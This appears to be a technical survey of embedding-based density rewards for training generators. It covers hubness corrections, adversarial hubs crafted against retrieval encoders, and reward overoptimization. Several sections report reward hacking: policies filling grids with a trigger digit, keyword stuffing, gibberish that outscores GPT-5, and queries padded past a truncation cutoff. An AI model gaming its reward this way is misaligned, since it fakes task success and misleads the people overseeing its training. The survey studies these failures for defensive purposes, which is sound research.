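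Hubs make neighbor relations one-sided. Thousands of points may list a hub, but the hub can list only $k$ of them. Most corrections therefore shrink the distance between points that are close by each other's standards and stretch it when only one of them is. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, compare several ways of doing this. One of them, the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure, replaces the distance $d(x,y)$ with

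$$d'(x,y)=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x\mu_y}}$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbors. A hub in a crowded region has a small $\mu$, so the division increases its distance from points in sparser regions. Local scaling, an older method, uses the distance to the $k$-th neighbor in place of the average.

Schnitzer and colleagues also introduce mutual proximity, which uses the whole data set. The mutual proximity of $x$ and $y$ is the share of points that are farther from both $x$ and $y$ than $x$ and $y$ are from each other. It is high only if $x$ and $y$ are each closer to the other than to most other points.

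The iterative contextual measure repeats the division until $\mu$ is nearly the same for every point. Schnitzer and colleagues used the single-step version because repeating the division seemed to add little, but Salvy and colleagues found a clear difference. The iterative version performed best in all 17 of their combinations of encoder and data set.

| Correction | Frequency of the top 1 percent, relative to average | Antihubs |
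|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Projection onto a sphere | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity | 4.5 | 8% |
| Contextual measure, one step | 3.1 | 3% |
| Contextual measure, repeated | 1.7 | 0% |

The repeated correction makes the estimated density equal at every reference point. That suits evaluating whether an output looks real. A density reward corrected this way would no longer score the dense middle of the reference set higher than its edges, which would remove one cause of dull outputs. But it would also no longer measure density in any useful sense, because a rare mistake in the reference set would count as much as a common good example.

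### Correcting the distances of new outputs

The repeated measure applies to a fixed data set. To score a generator, Salvy and colleagues extend it to new outputs with a method called GICDM. They first correct the real data alone, which gives each real point a scaling factor. Then, for each generated output, they choose a factor that makes its average distance to its real neighbors equal the average among real points.

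This step alone would make even a terrible output look normal, since the factor can shrink any distance. GICDM therefore compares the output's factor with those of its real neighbors and rejects the output if the difference is larger than it is for 95 percent of real points. A rejected output gets no credit for realism. The method applies the test at two neighborhood sizes because an output in an empty region can, by coincidence, have ordinary-looking distances at one size.

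Salvy and colleagues tested this with real data on two high-dimensional spheres and generated data on spheres with the radii and proportions swapped. The real and generated data never overlap, so every measure of realism or coverage should be zero. In high dimensions, all the standard metrics they tried rose above zero, including Density, Coverage and a symmetric version of Precision that Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed designed for the single sphere. After correction, they all stayed at zero.

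The correction also improved results on less artificial tests. On a benchmark of 30 checks, a version of Density that limits the influence of individual points passed 23 with GICDM and 18 without it. With DINOv3 embeddings, the correction also raised this metric's correlation with human error rates in distinguishing real from generated images, from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet. The changes were smaller with DINOv2 embeddings, which have less hubness, and on one dataset the correlation fell slightly.

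Stronger guidance makes an image generator's outputs more typical and less varied, so Coverage, a metric meant to penalize lost variety, should fall. When Salvy and colleagues added guidance to a generator, an uncorrected version of Coverage instead rose from 0.64 to 0.83. With GICDM, it fell from 0.79 to 0.55. A policy rewarded on the uncorrected score could therefore have earned more by narrowing its range.

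GICDM still misses some differences. If one dimension out of many has six times the correct variance, the others dominate the total distance and hide the error. The correction also often worsened agreement with human judgments for metrics that are sensitive to outliers in the real data. Part of the benchmark result depends on a judgment about what counts as good. The original benchmark gave credit to outputs packed near the center of a Gaussian, but Salvy and colleagues reversed this for the 64-dimensional case because real samples almost never fall near the center.

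### What a policy could still exploit

A hubness correction designed for evaluation is applied to outputs that weren't optimized against it. A policy trained on the corrected reward would adjust its outputs to exploit any flaws the correction doesn't fix.

With the one-step contextual measure, training would still reward the policy for moving its outputs toward the center, but less for each step. When an output moves inward, both $d(x,y)$ and the output's average neighbor distance $\mu_y$ shrink. Dividing by $\sqrt{\mu_y}$ cancels only half of the reduction in distance on a logarithmic scale. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, the center's distance to its nearest reference points is about 0.70 times a typical sample's before the correction and about 0.84 times after it.

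With mutual proximity, a policy has much less to gain by moving toward the center, because the score cannot exceed 1 and a typical sample in the same example already scores above 0.99 with its nearest reference points. However, an output at the center scores at least as well, so mutual proximity would not discourage a policy from moving there if another part of the reward favored it.

GICDM would reject the center of the Gaussian, because its neighbors are much closer to it than real points are to one another. It also scores each output independently, which would make it easy to use as a per-output reward. But the rejection test uses only distances. If a reference point's neighbors are typically a distance $s$ away, an output displaced from that point by $h$, at a right angle to the data, is about $\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$ from them. If the test tolerated distances 20 percent above normal, $h$ could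 reach $0.66s$. In high-dimensional data $s$ is large, so such an output could differ substantially from everything in the reference set.

The rejection test also does not stop a policy from repeating one acceptable output. Coverage with GICDM would penalize repetition, but a designer would first have to convert it into a reward for each output, as Erbach and colleagues did with the Fréchet distance.

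## Adversarial outputs: when the encoder misreads what it is given

Hubness corrections change the distances between embeddings, so they help only if each embedding describes its output correctly. An adversarial output's embedding does not match its content. With a reference set of good essays, for example, a string of disconnected words is adversarial if its embedding lies among those of the essays, whereas a bland essay near their center is merely degenerate. The string is also a hub if its embedding lies near the center, although natural hubs are ordinary texts.

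### Why different inputs share an embedding

An encoder has to discard information. It can give two paraphrases nearly the same embedding only by ignoring differences in their wording, and it also ignores differences that its developers never considered. A color image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 numbers, which an encoder might reduce to 1,024. For very small changes, the encoder acts almost like a linear function, so at least 149,504 independent changes to the pixels leave the embedding almost unchanged.

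Text can't change by tiny amounts, but there are far more texts than distinguishable embeddings. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{517}$ texts of 100 tokens. About $10^{331}$ regions are enough to cover all directions in a 384-dimensional space, if any two directions in a region have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The average region therefore holds more than $10^{180}$ texts, nearly all of them gibberish. This count does not prove that gibberish shares regions with good writing, since an encoder could map all gibberish to a separate part of the space. But ordinary training does little to produce that separation, because the training data contain little gibberish.

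*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for an idealized classifier. The paper divides each input into domain features, such as those that separate photographs from drawings, and a remainder independent of them. Suppose all the training data come from one domain, and the classifier's representation keeps what it needs to predict the class and as little else as possible. The representation then contains no information about the domain features, so a classifier trained only on photographs might treat a drawing as a photograph. Real networks don't compress their inputs this completely, so they may keep some information about the domain.

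A density estimate computed after the encoder cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. The reward has the form

$$r(y)=g(\phi(y))$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $g$ the density estimate. If $\phi(y)=\phi(y')$, the two outputs get the same reward whatever $g$ is, so a different estimator, a larger reference set or a hubness correction makes no difference. Chen's noise images were an easier case, because their embeddings still differed as a set from those of photographs.

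Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, studied density estimates as a way to flag unfamiliar images. They trained networks on handwritten digits and fitted Gaussians to the embeddings. With two older network designs, pictures of clothing got densities that overlapped with those of digits. With a newer design and a limit on how far each layer can stretch its input, the densities separated. The aim of that limit is to satisfy

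$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\le\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|\le K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

for some distance $d$ between inputs and positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents sudden jumps. However, no continuous encoder that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,024 can satisfy the lower bound for every pair of images. The clothing pictures were also ordinary photographs, which nobody had optimized to resemble digits.

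### Adversarial hubs

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, which they revised in 2026, optimized images against search systems. These systems embed text queries and images in the same space and return the images with the highest cosine similarity to the query. The attacker starts with any image $x$ and adds a small change $\delta$ that brings its embedding close to the mean $c$ of some sample queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$:

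$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,c\big),\qquad c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(q_i),\qquad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

Here the query embeddings have length one, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each color value. Moving the image's embedding toward the mean raises its average cosine similarity to the queries, so the attacker maximizes much the same score that Jiang and colleagues used to reward translations. The attacker searches for the changes using gradients through the encoder.

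One image, altered by at most 16 on the usual 255-point color scale using 100 random captions as sample queries, ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions. Among the 5,000 photographs it competed with, the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The right photograph ranked first for 48.4 percent of captions before such an image was added and for 10.9 percent afterward.

Under ImageBind, the encoder in this test, a caption had an average similarity of 0.311 with its own photograph and 0.454 with the mean of all the captions. The altered images reached 0.392, so by this measure they matched the average caption better than its own photograph did. A density reward that compared images with captions would have scored the altered images higher than the correct ones.

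The target's position matters more than its content. When the researchers aimed the image at the most central sample query instead of the mean of the sample queries, it ranked first for only 11.8 percent of captions. Even the most central real caption was apparently too far from the middle to serve as a universal match.

The advantage was smaller when the system compared images with images. In a test with 200 bird photographs, the altered images ranked first for only 5.5 percent of queries, although they reached the top ten for 87.7 percent. Zhang, Suya and colleagues suggest that this is because each type of data forms its own cluster. Two random images had an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 between a random image and the captions, so when the query is an image, the unaltered images are already much closer to it and harder to outrank. Most density rewards compare outputs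 with references of the same type, so the result with captions probably overstates the danger for them.

### Transfer between encoders

An image that fools one encoder may not fool another. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested this by building each hub with three encoders and trying it on a fourth. They also ran searches that used similarity scores but not gradients. The table shows the percentage of captions for which the altered image ranked first.

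| Encoder under attack | Built with the same encoder | Built with the other three | 100,000 trials without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4 | 76.2 | 0.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The two successful transfers worked because ImageBind reuses the core of OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder. Against the other two encoders, the hubs did little better than a random image, which would rank first for 0.02 percent of captions. An encoder with a different design is therefore a useful check on outputs not optimized against it, but a close relative of the rewarded encoder may make the same mistakes.

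### Hubness correction and detection

The researchers also tested a correction from *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021), which lowers the scores of images that rank highly for a bank of typical queries. It reduced the share of captions for which the universal hubs ranked first from 85.1 percent to 0, but the hubs still reached the top ten for 12.2 percent of captions.

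The correction did much less against hubs aimed at one concept, because it targets images that attract typical queries and these hubs attract few of them. To build them, the researchers divided the captions into 1,000 clusters of related meaning and used the mean of a single cluster as the target. These hubs ranked first for 100 percent of the captions in their cluster without the correction and 95.3 percent with it. For hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word, the rate fell from 28.6 to 22.9 percent.

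When a density reward compares each output with reference answers to the same prompt, the policy's task resembles this narrower attack. The policy only has to find an output close to a small group of related answers, not one close to everything, so a correction computed over all prompts might miss that output.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for hubs in a collection before anyone searches it. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears among the top 20 results, weighting higher ranks and closer matches more heavily. It then compares each count with the median. A second test measures how evenly an item's appearances spread over clusters of unrelated queries. Universal hubs scored 0.92 out of 1 on this test, compared with 0.06 for hubs aimed at one domain.

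In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the scanner found nine of the ten when it could flag 0.2 percent of the items, and all ten when it could flag 0.4 percent. Hubs aimed at one domain were harder to find. When 15 harmless universal hubs were also present, the scanner used all its flags on them and found none of the ten targeted hubs. It found all ten when it used only queries from the targeted domain, but an operator would have to know which domain to check.

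These results probably overstate how well the scanner works. Habler and colleagues optimized the planted hubs directly as vectors, with no corresponding real image or text, and the embedding of a real image may not get as close to the target. They also did not design the attack to avoid detection.

Hubs may also be harder to detect during policy training, because a policy that discovers one may produce it most of the time. Detection was perfect when hubs made up at most 2 percent of a collection. When they made up 30 percent, the scanner's main test ranked a random hub above a random clean item 82 percent of the time on average over five collections, and only 62 percent of the time for computer code. Guessing would score 50 percent. Scanning a batch of the policy's outputs could therefore fail. A designer could avoid the problem by adding outputs one at a time to a fixed collection of clean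 examples.

### Text encoders and the shape of the embedding space

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine text encoders in a similar way. They appended optimized text to a fixed statement to move the passage's embedding toward the mean embedding of sample queries, then added the passage to a collection of 8.8 million web passages. When they targeted a single known query, the passage always ranked first. The table shows how often a crafted passage reached the top ten for new queries on five of the encoders.

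| Encoder | Similarity measure | One passage, one concept | Ten passages, one concept | 100 passages, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif link these differences to two properties of the encoders. The first is the use of dot products, which grow with the length of an embedding. Under one version of Contriever, a crafted passage scored 4.29 with a query, while the query scored only 2.36 with itself. Rescaling embeddings to length one, as cosine similarity does, removes the advantage of a longer embedding. But mMPNet also uses dot products and was harder to attack than E5, so the similarity measure does not fully explain the differences.

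The second property is anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow part of the space. Unrelated statements and queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 under E5 and 0.02 under MiniLM. Among the encoders that use cosine similarity, those with more crowded embeddings were generally easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether crowding causes the weakness, and nine encoders are too few to settle it.

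How close queries are to their mean direction helps explain the pattern. Queries with an average similarity of $s$ to one another have an average similarity of about $\sqrt{s}$ to their mean direction, as in the earlier example with 0.25 and 0.5. For ImageBind's captions, $s=0.219$ gives 0.47, close to the measured 0.454. This exceeds the 0.311 between a caption and its own photograph, so one image can outrank nearly all the correct answers. For E5, taking $s$ as 0.69 gives 0.83, but the best genuine passages in two examples from the paper scored higher, between 0.85 and 0.91. This fits the finding that, for most encoders, a single passage aimed at queries on all topics almost never reached the top ten.

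An encoder's weakness in a search system does not translate directly into weakness as a reward. If the reward is average cosine similarity to the reference set, a typical reference example scores $s$ and an output at the mean direction scores $\sqrt{s}$. The difference is 0.14 for E5 and 0.11 for MiniLM. By this rough estimate, a policy would have almost as much to gain under MiniLM as under E5, even though attacks on search succeeded far more often under E5.

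A filter that removed improbable text caught the original adversarial passages, but the attack on E5 kept most of its effect when the optimization also favored text to which a language model assigned high probability. The resulting passages were loosely grammatical but made little sense. As with images, attacks transferred mainly between closely related text encoders.

### Can a trained policy find adversarial outputs?

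The attacks above relied mostly on gradients through the encoder, which a policy doesn't have. For an image with 150,528 color values, a small step in a random direction typically changes the score only about 1/388 as much as an equal step along the gradient. So the searches without gradients reached first place for at most 5 percent of captions after 100,000 trials. But those searches had to keep the image nearly unchanged, which a policy doesn't have to do.

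A language model seldom samples gibberish. If each out-of-place token had a probability of one in ten thousand, a run of 20 would appear about once in $10^{80}$ samples, far too rarely for training to reinforce it. The exploits that appear in ordinary training are often readable. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a policy trained to write very long texts for a learned reward model. The policy used stock openings, repeated itself in different words and inserted sophisticated terms that added nothing to the content.

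In an April 2026 experiment, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the sampling obstacle by placing a fixed substitution between the policy and the reward model, so that each token the policy wrote became a different token before scoring. In one version of the experiment, reported in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the two models had different vocabularies, and the researchers decoded the policy's token numbers with the reward model's vocabulary. In the other, the models shared a vocabulary, and the researchers shuffled it randomly. Even a sensible answer therefore reached the reward model as gibberish, and the policy could learn which kinds of gibberish scored well. Training used only the scores, with no gradients through the reward model and no KL penalty.

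The main target was a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The table compares its scores for the mapped text with its scores for GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text | Mean score | Responses that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Different vocabulary, after training | 33.64 | 97.6% |
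| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | 43.78 | 100% |

When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning text consisted of repeated programming terms, scraps of several languages and punctuation. Training also succeeded against a second reward model, which gave the two kinds of gibberish average scores of 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

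Random tokens scored low, which shows that the policy had to find particular patterns of nonsense to earn high rewards. Some of these patterns depended on length. With the different vocabulary, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048-token responses scored above 30.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can find adversarial text from scores alone. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary policy would do so, because Zhang, Huo and colleagues report no comparison without the substitution or with a KL penalty. The model of Kong and colleagues produced gibberish without a substitution, but it was trained with a novelty reward, which pushes a policy in the opposite direction from a density reward.

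A reward model's score has no fixed maximum, so gibberish can far outscore every good answer. A density reward, by contrast, cannot exceed its value at the densest point, though gibberish could still receive that maximum if the encoder placed it there.

The closest test of a policy on an embedding reward comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They trained a language model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The main reward was the cosine similarity $s$ between the output and a reference text under a frozen encoder, rescaled so that only similarity above a threshold $\tau$ counted:

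$$R_{\text{sim}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Language-model judges gave the policy's headlines a 16.1 percent higher win rate than headlines from supervised training, so the policy evidently did not turn to gibberish. One reason may be that the run was short, with one pass over the data after initial supervised training. The threshold may also have helped, because gibberish that scores below $\tau$ always earns zero, which gives the policy no signal about which gibberish is slightly better. In the substitution experiment, by contrast, training could start from very low scores and improve on them step by step.

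Zhang, Liu and colleagues did expect one kind of gaming. Because their encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings by design, it might reward text that mixes languages. Such text would be degenerate rather than adversarial, because the encoder would have represented its meaning correctly. To discourage it, they added a reward of 1 for text in the right script and gave $R_{\text{sim}}$ a weight of 1.5. Although they call the script check a hard constraint, mixed text could still earn more overall if it raised $R_{\text{sim}}$ by more than 0.67. They report no run without the check, so it is unclear whether the policy would otherwise have mixed languages.

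## Overoptimization: how the damage grows with training

The Tibetan training run ended after one pass over the data, and a short run may stop before any damage appears. A proxy reward can rank ordinary outputs well and still mislead a longer run, because training changes which outputs it has to rank. Suppose optimization multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimization. If $r^*$ is the true reward, then

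$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,r^*)$$

where both sides refer to the reweighted policy. The true reward rises as long as the two rewards go together among the outputs the policy now produces. It peaks when their covariance reaches zero and falls when the covariance turns negative. Testing a proxy on a fixed collection of outputs measures the covariance only at the start. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for a soft form of best-of-$n$ sampling.

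### Noise, unfamiliar outputs and learnable errors

The mildest failure is selecting for noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the output with the highest proxy score among 1,000 scores about 4.6 standard deviations of the true reward above average on the proxy, but only 2.3 on the true reward. The proxy overstates how good this output is, but the output is still good. Selecting from more outputs would still increase the true reward, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline.

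True reward can start to decline when the policy's outputs move outside the data used to fit the proxy. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train small generators to complete Sudoku grids. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. In one experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 0.1 percent of invalid grids that ended in 1, but 65.9 percent of those that ended in another digit. During training, the generator's average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10 percent of its completions were valid.

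A policy can also exploit errors in the classifier's training data. In another experiment, the classifier learned from a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that ended in 7 and were labeled valid. It was 99.3 percent accurate on test data. The generator soon ended about 85 percent of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15 percent of its completions were valid. When a generator instead imitated the positive examples, errors included, 74.7 percent of its completions were valid. A policy can learn to apply "end in 7" to every prompt, but it can't learn to exploit independent noise, which is drawn anew for each output.

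Such errors can be too rare to affect an accuracy test. Even if only one output in 1,000 triggers an error, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such output. Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest proxy reward, so their Sudoku results show how bad the outcome can be rather than what is typical.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring a decline in quality requires many judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

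With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(a-bd),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(a-b\log d)$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the two methods. Setting the derivative of the best-of-$n$ curve to zero gives $a-2bd=0$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$, where the score is $a^2/4b$. The score returns to its starting level at twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$ puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the score is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The return to the starting level comes at $e$ times that $d$, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

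This invented example uses $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, and $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ for reinforcement learning. The number of samples in the second column is calculated from the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling, which is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

| KL divergence | Samples for best-of-$n$ | True reward, best-of-$n$ | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
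| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | – | – | 0 |

Best-of-$n$ sampling is hard to push far past its peak, because each further unit of KL divergence takes almost three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way. In the real experiments, it also used more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a given gold score, so the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

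Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline was weaker with larger proxies. They attribute the $b$ term mostly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, but did not test this directly. They also note that the reinforcement-learning formula fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

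### Later tests

The overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and found that the formula fit this measure with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

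More training data for the proxy raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit almost equally well. Based on their theory, they suggest letting the KL divergence grow like $\log M$, so doubling the data would justify only 0.7 nats more. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalize between similar responses. In the experiments, they selected or reweighted existing outputs rather than training a policy.

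Under best-of-$n$, the expected true reward can change direction more than once as $n$ grows. This contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, who tried to prove that the rise and fall is general. Their theorem says that, under best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward is. As a counterexample, suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are worth 1, as are the top 0.1 percent, and the rest are worth 0. The expected true reward then rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.05 with 50, and climbs to 0.63 with 1,000. For best-of-$n$, the theorem's conclusion holds if quality rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases. A density reward could violate this condition. With a narrow kernel, for example, bland outputs might score above varied good ones,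 and copies of good reference examples above both.

In their simulations, reversing the relation between proxy and true reward for only the top 5 percent of responses was enough for a softer selection rule to earn about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-$n$ at around 50 samples. With 50 samples, best-of-$n$ has a 92 percent chance of selecting a response from that top 5 percent.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on human-written stories, but policies trained with the other judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's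 gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain these results.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Policy size mattered more in the experiments of Raychev and colleagues. With a reasoning judge, their 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and their 8-billion one around step 130. With a judge that answered without reasoning first, larger policies did better. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, which may have favored judges of the same kind. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the run with the non-reasoning judge only 42 times.

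### Linear rewards on embeddings

Many reward models are a linear layer on an embedding. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, for example, replaced the output layer of a language model with one that computes a single number from the final hidden vector:

$$r(y)=w\cdot\phi(y)+c$$

Training on a pair of answers changes $w$ only along the difference between their embeddings. If the encoder is frozen and no pair's embeddings differ along some direction $u$, then $w\cdot u$ keeps its random starting value. Suppose good answers score up to 2 and $w\cdot u$ is 0.3. An output 10 units along $u$ then gains 3 points, more than any good answer's total score, even though the training pairs contain no evidence that $u$ is related to quality.

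The risk is smaller in directions where the training data do vary. Suppose someone fits $w$ by ordinary regression to 10,000 labels, using embeddings in 768 dimensions, and the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1. If an output is 10 standard deviations from the training data in a random direction, its score is typically off by 0.1. If it is equally far away in the direction of the error in $w$, its score is off by about 2.8. A reward model can therefore score unfamiliar outputs fairly accurately while a search for high scores finds large errors. Training a real reward model usually adjusts the encoder too, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

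A density reward has the opposite effect in unfamiliar directions. If the reference embeddings hardly vary along $u$, a step in that direction lowers the reward, so the more likely error is rejecting a good new output. This is why the Mahalanobis penalty of Miao, Ding and colleagues can offset the errors of a linear reward.

However, a density reward depends on both the reference set and the encoder's training data. It discourages the policy from moving away from the reference set in embedding space, but not from writing text unlike anything the encoder was trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in general as strong optimization pushing a policy into sparsely covered regions of the output space. Under a density reward, an output from such a region would score well only if the encoder mapped it to a dense region of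 embedding space.

### What may carry over to density rewards

The early rise in proportion to $d$ probably carries over, since it is a general effect of selection. Suppose a policy's embeddings start as a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, like the reference set, and the reward is the log density. Reweighting the policy by this reward shrinks the Gaussian toward its center, and the average reward at first rises by about $27.7d$ nats. At a KL divergence of 5, the policy has gained about 60 of the 384 nats that separate a typical output from the peak, and at 74 it has gained half of them. Best-of-1,000 sampling, with a KL divergence of 5.9, would also gain about 60. A density reward could therefore look safe under best-of-$n$ sampling and still fail in a long training run.

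Optimization should select for noise in density rewards too, because a density estimate from a finite reference set is too high in some places, and optimization favors them.

In the experiments with gold models, the later decline in quality reflects errors in the proxy. With a density reward, quality could fall even if the density were exact, because the densest output may be dull. The shape of the curve and the values of $a$ and $b$ therefore need to be measured for density rewards. A researcher could train a policy on density under one encoder, save it at regular KL distances, and have people compare its outputs with those of the reference policy.

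### Keyword stuffing and bounded rewards

Policies trained on linear reward heads have produced nonsense. Fu and colleagues asked one such policy for slides about chip design in aerospace, and it replied with a stream of technical and aerospace words that meant almost nothing. Another policy, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, described the Caribbean at length without giving prices. The policies generated these responses themselves, unlike the text in the gibberish experiment with reward models, which was made by scrambling vocabulary.

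They then tested whether limiting the reward would help. Their method subtracts the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer from the reference policy and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$r_{\text{bounded}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Raising the score difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to this reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained policy to its starting point, after adjusting for length, along with scores out of 10 on a conversation benchmark.

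| Reward | Win rate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped near its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the average score, so the policy can always increase its reward. With rescaling, the policy did well for one pass over the data but got worse during a second, while with the sigmoid it stayed good. The sigmoid did little to raise the best quality reached during training. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less.

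The sigmoid reduces the pull of extreme scores without changing which output scores highest for a given reference answer. Fu and colleagues argue that it also stabilizes the critic, a network that predicts future rewards in some training algorithms. GRPO has no critic and divides rewards by their spread within each group. In a group of two answers, score differences of 5 and 6 therefore give the same relative rewards with or without the sigmoid. This may explain why the sigmoid helped less with GRPO. When Fu and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw scores but ended near 62 percent with the sigmoid.

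Many density rewards already have an upper limit, such as 1 for cosine similarity, so bounding them further would probably add little. A limit also does not help if the scorer cannot detect the problem. *A Continuously Reward-Finetuned LLM Query Rewriter* (2026) describes a policy that rewrote search queries for a learned relevance model and padded them with several possible meanings, which slightly raised its reward. The model scored only the beginning of each query, so text past the cutoff could not lower the reward. Text encoders often cut off long inputs as well.

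### Embedding similarity in language training

The Tibetan study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues is the best counterevidence, because its policies also improved on measures that the reward did not use. In translation, similarity to the reference text, as measured by the reward's encoder, rose from 0.559 to 0.716. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, rose from 0.395 to 0.452.

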